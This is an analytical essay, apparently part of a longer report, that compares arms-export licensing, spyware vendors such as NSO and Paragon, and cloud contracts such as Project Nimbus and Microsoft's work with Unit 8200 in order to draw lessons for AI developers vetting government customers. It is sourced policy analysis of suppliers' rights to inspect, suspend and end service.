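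Al-Haq, a Palestinian human-rights organisation, challenged the exemption. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, describes one argument on Al-Haq's side, that Britain could have told the pool's operators not to send British parts to Israel. The judges replied that the programme's founding memorandum didn't allow one country to issue such an instruction, and that ministers could reasonably conclude the other partners would never agree to it. The Irish Times' *UK court rejects case against lawfulness of Britain exporting fighter jet parts* (2025) quotes the judges describing a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and leaving the programme.

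The High Court refused permission for Al-Haq's claim in June 2025. Ministers had not argued that the exports passed the test. The government had reserved the right to take "specific measures" in specific cases when it issued the criteria in 2021, and officials advised the Business Secretary that he could depart from the criteria for F-35 parts. He set the criteria aside, so the court held that there was no application of them to review. Al-Haq also could not rely directly on the Arms Trade Treaty, because Parliament has not made the treaty's obligations part of domestic law.

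In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*. Al-Haq had argued that ministers never assessed how serious or likely the violations were. The court thought ministers could rationally skip that assessment because they believed the need to supply parts "would always outweigh" any such risk. It considered it the executive's role to weigh national security against Israel's conduct.

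CAAT, a British group that campaigns against the arms trade, concluded in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal* that the government can name no upper limit to the crimes Israel could commit with the jets. This slightly overstates the government's legal position, since an appeal judge recorded that the government had not argued that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. But it is hard to hold ministers to a limit they won't state. The Global Legal Action Network, which supported the case, correctly stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the court did not find the exemption compatible with humanitarian law. The rulings settled who decides, but left open whether the supply is legal under international law.

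Elsewhere the test has restricted exports. By September 2026 Britain had suspended or refused more than 80 licences for arms exports to Israel, though F-35 parts stayed largely exempt, according to *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026). A few days later, Middle East Monitor's *UK’s ‘double lock’ on arms exports to Israel* (2026) reported CAAT's complaint that a "double lock" on exports had led to no new suspensions. Both reports can be true, because officials can refuse new applications without suspending existing licences.

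An EU state would formally have less room to do what Britain did. Criterion five lets it consider its own and its allies' security, but "without prejudice" to the human-rights criteria. Under the EU guide, however, officials assessing components that another country will build into a product and re-export should consider how important their defence relationship with that country is. A determined government could probably use this provision to reach the British result without announcing an exemption.

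### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Weapons checks depend on counting the goods. Someone with access to a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would reveal very little about whether the model had been copied. If the developer hosts the model, the customer has no copy to count, but the developer's logs may show how the customer uses it. Those logs would be better evidence of misuse than Golden Sentry usually collects, but the developer loses access to them if the model runs on an air-gapped system.

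Officials also rely on knowing what a weapon does. They can ask whether a coastguard needs a particular missile, and an unconvincing answer is a warning sign. But nearly every office in a defence ministry has a legitimate need for a language model, including the offices that worry the developer, so asking about need rarely helps the developer tell them apart. The developer therefore has to give more weight to the user's record and institutions and less to the product.

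The thresholds also give odd results for a general-purpose product. Suppose each use of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a serious violation, independently of the others. Over a million uses, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. A literal reading of "more likely than not" would then bar supply to almost any large army, however well governed, while a small and brutal police unit with fewer uses might pass. A developer would do better to estimate how many serious abuses to expect, how bad they would be and how much the model would add to them.

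Licensing officials decide before delivery, and the American test of 2018 covers only what the government knows "at the time of authorization". But a model that drafts reports this year may be able to run an intelligence operation after next year's update. The EU guide encourages, but does not require, states to reassess licences when new information appears. A developer should treat each major new model as new information, since it is in effect selling the same customer a different product.

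The F-35 case suggests that arms exporters can keep some control after delivery, much as a developer can switch off a hosted model. Modern aircraft need spare parts for decades, so Britain still had leverage after delivery, but it decided that the consequences of using it would be too serious. A developer that can close one customer's account without affecting the others has a weaker excuse for not acting. It could end up in Britain's position if it supplies several agencies through a shared platform and can't cut off one of them separately.

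The comparison is weakest for domestic sales. Export tests cover foreign buyers, so no licensing official applies them when a country's army buys from a domestic company. An American developer that supplies the Pentagon can use the EU's questions, but it has to answer them about its own government, which also regulates it.

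## Surveillance technology sellers and their government customers, 2011 to 2026

Under export law, officials assess the buyer and the seller mostly fills in forms. Since 2011 sellers have also had their own duty to assess buyers, and spyware sales have been the hardest test of it. In the early 2010s, researchers repeatedly found that governments that persecuted their critics had European spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recounts how Ethiopia used two such products against opposition members and journalists abroad, and how the United Arab Emirates used the same two against Ahmed Mansoor, an activist now serving a 15-year sentence. The main international control list had no category for such software at the time, so sellers often needed no licence, and in those cases no official reviewed the customer.

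### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every company, whether or not it needs a licence, but have no legal force. Their steps are much the same as the OECD's for AI companies. A company publicly commits to respecting human rights, finds and reduces harms, and repairs those it causes or contributes to.

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it was involved. Suppose police break into a reporter's phone. A vendor whose own staff break in for the police causes the harm. A vendor that trains the officers, knowing that they go after reporters, contributes to it. A company that sold the police an ordinary database, in which officers later file the stolen messages, is probably only linked to it. According to Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy, while a contributor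 should do the same for its share and use its influence to reduce the rest. They say a company that is only linked to the harm should use its influence but owes no remedy.

Every vendor therefore has a reason to describe itself as merely linked to a customer's abuses. That claim becomes less convincing over time, because a vendor that keeps supplying a customer after reading credible reports about it can't easily deny a part in later abuses.

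The Principles call this ability to change what the customer does "leverage". Ruggie (2016), who drafted them, wrote that a company with too little leverage should try to get more, but that ending the relationship must remain an option, particularly if the abuse is severe and nothing improves in a reasonable time. A spyware vendor has plenty of leverage during a contract because phone makers keep fixing the flaws its product exploits, so the customer needs constant updates. The vendor loses most of that leverage when it leaves. This is a real argument for staying with a bad customer for a while, though it also suits the vendor's commercial interests.

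### The State Department's guidance of 2020

On 30 September 2020 the US State Department turned the Principles into practical advice for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, or to private buyers close to them. The advice, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2020) summarised, covers any product that can collect or exploit sensitive data about people, even if the seller never intended that use. It gives data analytics as an example, so a language model that sorts intercepted messages would surely count.

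| Subject | What the seller should examine | Red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Credible reports on the specific agency; any targeting of journalists or minorities; its ties to the security services | Past misuse of similar products; continuing detention of journalists or activists; a conflict in the region |
| Law | Rules on intercepting messages and reading stored ones | No written or public law; vague powers; compulsory data sharing with abusive governments |
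| Oversight | Which bodies supervise surveillance, and whether the state applies its surveillance laws in practice | No independent court or other body supervising data collection |
| Other users | Resellers, contractors and the risk that another body gets the product | The named end user is probably not the only one |

Under the State Department's guidance, a red flag is a reason for the seller to investigate further, but it doesn't by itself rule out the sale. The guidance sets no level of risk at which a seller must refuse, whereas an EU state must refuse an arms licence if there is a "clear risk". Two careful companies could therefore find the same red flags, make opposite decisions, and both say they had followed the guidance.

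The State Department's suggested contract terms are more concrete. The seller should limit use to match the risks it found, and restrict who may analyse, store and share the data. It should reserve the right to withhold updates and training, and to end the contract unilaterally if it finds, "in its sole discretion", evidence of misuse. It should also keep control of the product through cloud access or licence keys that expire. After the sale, the seller should reassess the customer before each renewal and after political changes. If it receives a credible and significant complaint, it should disable the product or limit updates until it has investigated. At least once a year, it should report publicly on its due diligence and on credible complaints.

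These terms suit a developer that hosts its own model, but they are much harder to get from an American agency, as the limits on suspension in Anthropic's Carahsoft terms show.

The guidance never had legal force. Herbert Smith Freehills, another law firm, noted at the time that it was voluntary and imposed no obligations under US law. It did gain some indirect weight, because the Commerce Department considers human rights when it decides on export licences, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) pointed exporters to the guidance as a way to assess a buyer.

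There appears to be no public announcement withdrawing or reaffirming the guidance, but institutional support for it has shrunk. The 2025 reorganisation plan eliminated the office that led US policy on business and human rights, according to Just Security. The Congressional Research Service reports that the State Department's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 has no general goal of promoting democracy and human rights.

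In its 2020 guidance, the State Department told sellers to start with its annual country reports on human rights. Officials have since told the editors of those reports to cut about two-thirds of the content, including references to interference with privacy, according to WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights*. A company selling surveillance tools can still use the questions in the guidance, but it now has to find more of the answers elsewhere.

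### The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021

The EU made part of this duty binding. Its revised regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, took effect in September 2021 and requires licences to export listed surveillance technology. A catch-all clause extends to unlisted products that meet the regulation's definition of cyber-surveillance, so new kinds of spyware can be controlled before they are listed. The definition covers products specially designed for covert surveillance. It probably excludes a general-purpose language model but might include a version built for an interception agency.

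National authorities are required only to consider the destination's human-rights record before they grant a licence, which Human Rights Watch thinks is too weak. Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, exporters should screen every end user and assess the risk of each transaction, using a list of warning signs about customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Issues New Export Due Diligence Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Tech* (2024).

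The effectiveness of EU export licensing is hard to assess because the European Commission publishes the licensing data in a form that hides which technology went where. Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 member states and got partial answers. Bulgaria had licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have well-documented records of using such tools against critics. The Commission told Human Rights Watch (2026) that member states alone are responsible for licensing decisions. It said it had grouped the data because so few companies export these products that more detail could identify them.

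That explanation may well be true, but it means the public learns less about smaller, riskier markets. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the regulation in 2026.

### NSO Group

NSO Group is the Israeli maker of Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. It says it sells only to government intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. NSO also says that its staff first assess human rights in the buyer's country as a whole, and that it generally drops opportunities where the risks are "unduly high". Contracts limit the use of Pegasus to cases of serious crime and terrorism. Customers also promise to tell NSO immediately about any potential misuse, so the company relies partly on agencies to report their own abuses, such as spying on reporters.

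Export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus also have to approve NSO Group's sales, and the company's 2021 *NSO Transparency Report* presents this as a further safeguard. The report says that human-rights reviews had led the company to reject more than $300 million in sales.

*Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch article from January 2026, reports NSO's later figures. NSO said that it suspended or terminated six government customers in 2022 and 2023, losing $57 million in revenue. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It cut off one customer and imposed human-rights training and monitoring on another, but gave no information about the third case. It also said it refused more than $20 million in new business that year. NSO's report on 2025 has no such figures, although the company published it while trying to enter the American market.

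The refusals are hard to assess, since NSO names no customers and could be counting inquiries that were never likely to become sales. The terminations are more informative, because seven governments presumably passed some check before NSO signed with them, and it later suspended or dropped all seven. So even on the company's own figures, its screening let through a fair number of customers that it came to regard as unacceptable.

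In Poland, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau requested surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza while he was running the opposition's election campaign. Brejza told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. Poland is an EU member and an anti-corruption bureau sounds like a desirable customer, so a vendor assessing risk only by country would have had trouble identifying this risk. It would have been more useful to ask who controlled the bureau and what would happen if it targeted the government's rivals.

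In El Salvador, someone used Pegasus against staff of the news outlet El Faro at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks became more frequent just before major investigations came out. The journalists sued partly to make NSO name the client. In Serbia, Amnesty International found in February 2025 that Pegasus had targeted two journalists. According to The Record, this was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented such targeting there, so the problem continued after the years in which NSO says its compliance work was getting results.

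### What the courts did to the vendors

WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 campaign that used its service to attack about 1,400 people. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. Five months later Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut that to $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). NSO says dropping six customers cost it about fourteen times the reduced award. The comparison leaves out legal fees and the order's possible effect on NSO's business, but damages of that size give a vendor little reason to drop a paying customer.

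The order has also proved hard to enforce. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said in June 2026 that NSO was still targeting WhatsApp users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*). An investigator for Meta described 23 new accounts with technical signs that the company associates with NSO's testing. In October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, finding that the evidence was not "clear and convincing". WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods so that spyware makers would not learn to evade them, which the judge called "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

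The WhatsApp case was about NSO's misuse of WhatsApp's servers, so it did not settle whether NSO had chosen its customers responsibly. The El Faro suit addressed that question more directly, but a California judge dismissed it on 30 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The journalists' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute intend to appeal.

In February 2026, a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator, and three other executives linked to the company. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The executives face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended the sentences pending appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

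### Paragon and the promise to sell only to democracies

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli company, marketed itself as more careful than its competitors. A former commander of Israel's signals-intelligence unit founded it in 2019. The company said it sold its spyware, Graphite, only to democracies, mainly the United States and its allies, and banned customers from targeting journalists and civil society.

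In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's Graphite spyware had been used to target about 90 of its users. Some were in Italy, and Paragon's contracts with Italian agencies ended soon afterwards, though the company and the Italian authorities gave conflicting accounts of who ended them and why. That June, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones, published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the iPhones of at least two European journalists, including the Italian reporter Ciro Pellegrino. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon* quotes Citizen Lab's researchers linking both cases to the same Paragon operator.

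Italian intelligence had also targeted the activists Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio. The parliamentary committee that oversees the services found this surveillance lawful, which the activists dispute. If the committee was right, a democratic government can obey its own law while carrying out the kind of surveillance that Paragon said it did not allow. If Paragon had accepted an "all lawful uses" term, it would have had no contractual grounds to object to those three cases.

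Paragon's break with Italy is the best evidence in its favour, since few vendors have publicly lost a Western government customer over misuse. But Italian prosecutors have been investigating the abuses for over a year, and Paragon has not answered the requests they sent through Israel, according to *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026).

Paragon also had a $2 million contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In October 2024, a week after news of the deal broke, the Biden administration paused it to check whether it complied with an executive order restricting commercial spyware. The Trump administration lifted the pause in 2025, according to the digital-rights group Access Now. ICE later told members of Congress that it was using spyware against fentanyl traffickers and that this was constitutional (Gallagher, *ICE Tells Lawmakers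 It's Using Spyware in Fight Against Fentanyl*, 2026). Lawmakers and rights groups feared ICE might also use the spyware against immigrants or its own critics.

ICE's contract with Paragon closed out on 20 January 2026, according to a federal procurement notice cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In May the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. There is little public evidence either way about misuse. The news site 404 Media sued for the records, and ICE redacted most of what it released.

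Under a rule of selling only to democracies, a vendor would have approved both ICE and the Italian services without examining the agencies themselves. The rule works reasonably well for excluding the worst buyers, but a vendor whose customers are all democracies can't use it to distinguish between them and has to assess each agency.

### Who found the misuse

Most of the people who exposed these cases worked outside the companies. In 2021, journalists coordinated by Forbidden Stories revealed how widely Pegasus was used. Amnesty and Citizen Lab examined victims' phones, and WhatsApp detected attacks on its own service. This record is somewhat lopsided because outsiders publish their findings and vendors rarely do. NSO may have caught some customers misusing Pegasus itself, but its reports contain too little detail to tell.

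NSO replies that its safeguards work and are improving. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes a "significant decrease" in reports of misuse during 2022 and 2023 and credits the company's compliance work. NSO could also point out that it gave up $57 million in revenue and that government regulators approved its exports. These are fair points, and giving up that much revenue is more than public relations. Still, fewer reports may mean that customers behaved better or that they got better at hiding misuse. The documents 404 Media obtained include a vendor's assurance that customers can use its tool without being caught, according to beSpacific's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* (2026). Such secrecy makes it harder for anyone to complain to the vendor.

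An AI developer could detect misuse by a government customer better than these surveillance vendors if it hosts the model and reads its own logs, but it would probably do worse if the model runs on an air-gapped system. Spyware leaves traces on the victim's phone, which a laboratory such as Citizen Lab can examine years later. If an agency collects someone's messages, lawfully or not, and has a language model search them for signs of dissent, the model leaves no traces on that person's phone. The developer would then have to rely on a leak from inside the agency to learn of the misuse.

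## Cloud contracts with Israel's government and military, 2021 to 2026

A supplier that learns of misuse from a leak can act on it only if its contract allows it to. In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Google and Amazon also serve the Israeli military, but their contract reportedly forbids them to cut off services in this way. All three companies supply AI tools as well as storage, so an AI developer could end up with either kind of contract.

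### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to Israel's ministries, security services and army. Microsoft lost the tender. Google and Amazon promised to serve the government from data centres in Israel, which keeps the government's data away from foreign regulators, according to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

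The Israeli government published some of the terms in a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement portal. The Intercept reported in *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* that Israel had "adjusted" both companies' service agreements and that only the adjusted terms apply. The government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues. The Finance Ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with the ordinary ones.

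A separate contract document covers a "digital marketplace", where Israeli agencies can get other companies' software that Google hosts. The document rules out any restrictions, including "permitted use" rules. If an AI developer sold its model through a marketplace like this, its usage policy might not bind the buyer.

The harshest terms are known from leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract, which the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported on in October 2025. According to +972, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. A company that restricted that use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to the ministry's analysis, the government can use any service as long as it doesn't break Israeli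 law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

The leaked contract also provides for a secret signal. When a court orders a cloud company to hand over a customer's data, it often forbids the company to tell the customer. A Nimbus supplier under such an order must pay Israel, within 24 hours of handing over the data, an amount that identifies the country where the order was made. The amount in shekels is the country's telephone dialling code followed by enough zeros to make four digits, so an Italian order (+39) would mean a payment of 3,900 shekels and an American one (+1) a payment of 1,000. If the supplier concludes that it can't reveal even the country, it must pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000.

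Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that such payments could break a court's secrecy order, though other experts thought they might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law. Neither company answered when reporters asked if it had ever used the signal, and there is no public evidence that either has.

| Reported term | Evidence |
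|---|---|
| Adjusted terms replace the suppliers' standard ones | The Israeli government's published overview |
| The government may use any service in the catalogue | The same overview |
| Suppliers cannot restrict which data the government moves in | A leaked Google report and leaked Finance Ministry documents |
| Suppliers cannot suspend service over a breach of their terms | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |
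| Suppliers must signal secret foreign orders | Leaked Finance Ministry documents |
| Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years | A leaked Google report |

There is also some public evidence for the bar on suspension. Shortly after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether a supplier could ever terminate the service, and he said the tender requirements did not allow it.

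### What Google knew before it signed

Google had examined the customer and the contract before it won the bid. In December 2020, one of its lawyers warned executives that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract", that the government could change the terms unilaterally, and that Google would have almost no ability to sue over forbidden uses.

In an internal report in January 2021, Google staff warned that Israel could use the service to facilitate human-rights violations, including in the West Bank. They expected "very limited visibility" into what the customer did, and understood that the government could use the service for any purpose that did not violate applicable law. This was in substance an "all lawful uses" term, accepted five years before the Pentagon demanded one from its AI suppliers. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project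 Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) gives the fullest account of the report, parts of which the New York Times had reported earlier in an article that Deccan Herald carried.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. Google's staff recommended seeking more assurances from the government, but it is unclear whether the company got any. The report estimated possible revenue at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to Israeli companies. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Google had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

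Google's staff and advisers investigated well, identifying the sensitive customers, the likely abuse and the loss of oversight before the company was committed. But their findings had no visible effect on the terms or on the decision to bid. A developer that wants its review to matter has to decide beforehand which findings would make it turn down a contract.

Google's leaked reports also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information that they could not share with Google. These employees may be best placed to notice misuse, but they could not tell the executives who would have to respond. OpenAI's cleared staff could face the same problem at the Pentagon.

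### The companies' denials

Google says that Nimbus customers agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. It called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality obligations and could not see its customers' workloads. Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it forces companies to break the law was baseless, and refused to discuss confidential terms.

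Google's statement about its policy may well be literally true, because Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy, according to a leaked Google report. But in the same report, Google's staff wrote that any conflict between the company's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favor. If the leaked contract is accurate, Google also can't cut off an agency that breaks the policy, so compliance would depend in practice on Israel's goodwill.

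Reporting in November 2026 challenged Amazon's claim that it does not see its customers' work. Documents obtained by the Guardian show that the Israeli army moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), another account of the same investigation, reports that the army had informed Amazon of this use. If so, Amazon knew about it without having to inspect the army's data. Its only remaining explanation would be that the contract left it unable to object, but the company has not said this.

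EFF, an American digital-rights group, has been writing to Amazon and Google about Nimbus since late 2024. It says Amazon ignored its letters, while Google repeatedly promised answers but took no meaningful action.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft supplied Israel's defence ministry on its standard commercial terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In late 2021 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, met Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Nadella supported building the unit a segregated area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

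Azure let Unit 8200 store the calls of millions of people, whereas its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands of suspects. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

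Microsoft disputes much of this. It says that Nadella attended the meeting for ten minutes, that the purpose was cybersecurity, and that the company never knew of any surveillance of civilians. But an intelligence source told +972 that although executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was, it was not hard to figure out because the customer had run out of room for audio files.

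The sequence from publication to suspension took seven weeks:

- On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its partners published their investigation. Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review had found no evidence to date that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza.
- On 15 August Microsoft announced a further review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.
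- On 25 September it told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services.

Microsoft reached this decision without opening any of the ministry's files. Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Those records contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

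So a supplier can learn a fair amount without reading what its customer stores. Some of those business records must have existed when the first review ended in May, but that review concerned harm to people in Gaza. The Guardian later identified a specific unit, a location and a type of file, and such details make the relevant records much easier to find.

Microsoft's refusal to look further is defensible, because hospitals, banks and governments would be reluctant to use a cloud whose owner opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But a promise not to open files also protects customers that break the rules. Microsoft partly addressed this problem by acting on incomplete evidence and then giving the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published any answer from the ministry.

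After the August investigation was published, an army spokesperson said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the ministry had been using its storage, though the spokesperson may have meant only that Microsoft's employees took no part in handling the files.

### Where the data went

Unit 8200 probably lost very little data in the suspension. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in the Guardian (*Israel/OPT*) that the unit appeared to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of their August story. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up the data before losing access, according to The Times of Israel (*IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*).

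Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon. Microsoft later referred to reports of a planned transfer to "a competing cloud platform", without naming it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the transfer took place. Amazon would suit the unit because the Nimbus contract reportedly lets the government put any data it likes on Amazon's servers and stops Amazon from suspending the service. Microsoft's refusal may therefore have led the unit to move its surveillance to a supplier with less power to stop it.

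The suspension still ended Microsoft's contribution to something its terms forbid, forced the unit to rearrange a project it had spent years building, and showed other military customers that Microsoft would enforce its terms. But there is little evidence that it changed anything for the Palestinians whose calls were in the archive.

### The Israel manager and the close of the inquiry

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, would step down at the end of the month. Globes reported that investigators from headquarters had come to Israel several weeks earlier and summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. In *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth under him and did not link his departure to the inquiry.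 Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France took temporary charge.

Microsoft declined to respond to Globes, so the link between the inquiry and the departure rests on the newspaper's reporting. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group founded by Microsoft employees, accused the company of trying to conceal its actions, according to The National (2026). EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that people could lose their jobs for breaking human-rights commitments, but complained that the public had to infer the connection.

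Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, the date given in Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and announced work in five areas:

- Microsoft is changing the review it carries out before signing national-security contracts. A team has examined the existing process and is developing ways to apply it more effectively.
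- It is reviewing how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States, so that employees understand how to handle clearance requirements in their work for Microsoft.
- It will periodically review its acceptable-use and national-security policies, and how they apply, when a project changes or political circumstances do. Its human-rights team is re-examining which events should trigger additional checks and how specialists should escalate concerns.
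- It will give employees more guidance on what the policies mean in practice and when to raise a question.
- Employees can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology through a new channel, "Trusted Technology Review", anonymously if they wish.

The reporting channel is the most concrete of these because it already exists. It also addresses a weakness, since Microsoft's own engineers were among the people who knew most about the Unit 8200 project. It would help less if those engineers held Israeli clearances that stopped them from describing what they had seen. Microsoft promises to keep following local clearance laws but hasn't explained how it will resolve that conflict.

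The stronger review before contracts could do more, but Microsoft has not said what it will ask customers or which answers would lead it to refuse them. Google's experience with Nimbus suggests that finding the risk is the easier part of such a review. The reviews after political changes cover risks that a check before signing can't. Microsoft began working with Unit 8200 in 2021, and according to an intelligence officer, the army became more enthusiastic about storing surveillance data from Gaza in the cloud after the war began in October 2023.

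### What continued

Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation, and it helps Israel defend its networks. Amnesty International pointed out in September 2025 that Microsoft had confirmed in its own statement that it was still supplying the ministry. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) published a letter from several rights groups asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

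Critics are right that most of Microsoft's products remained available after the suspension, although no one has published how much of the contract's value it removed. Whether that was a failure depends partly on what the remaining services do. Office software for a payroll department and protection against hackers don't obviously contribute to surveillance. Translation is harder to judge, because an intelligence unit with millions of Arabic phone calls could use it to process them. Microsoft has not published a list of the units that receive it.

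Microsoft has not published Covington's full report or an exact list of the services it disabled. According to Globes, the inquiry later examined other units and found uses that Microsoft considered violations, but the June summary doesn't identify any. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human-rights due diligence worked, The National reported.

A new complaint in the Netherlands bears on the claim that Microsoft's controls are improving. On 7 December 2026 the campaign group Ekō and The Rights Forum, a Dutch organisation, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). They allege, based on internal documents from a whistleblower, that a Microsoft data centre at Middenmeer processes data from an app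 that Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) adds that permit holders may have to confirm their return to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location. The groups call some of the app's tracking features high-risk capabilities but don't claim to have proved that anyone uses them.

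Microsoft said it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions. It also repeated its 2025 position that, for privacy reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads. It therefore still depends heavily on outsiders and whistleblowers to discover this sort of use.

### The rights that made action possible

| Supplier's right | Microsoft's standard terms | Nimbus, as reported |
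|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Microsoft checked its own business records but not the customer's files | Google expected "very limited visibility"; Amazon says it has none into workloads |
| Suspend | Microsoft disabled specified services over its terms of use | The contract forbids it and imposes penalties |
| End | Microsoft has not ended the relationship; the contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026 | A ministry lawyer said suppliers cannot terminate |
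| Refuse a transfer | Microsoft did not stop the unit from taking its data elsewhere | Suppliers cannot refuse data that the government chooses to move in |

Of these, the right to suspend mattered most. Microsoft could use it against particular subscriptions, on evidence short of proof, without asking a court or the customer. If Microsoft could only have ended the whole contract, it would have had to choose between tolerating the archive and withdrawing email and cyber-defence from an entire ministry during a war, and it would probably have tolerated the archive for longer.

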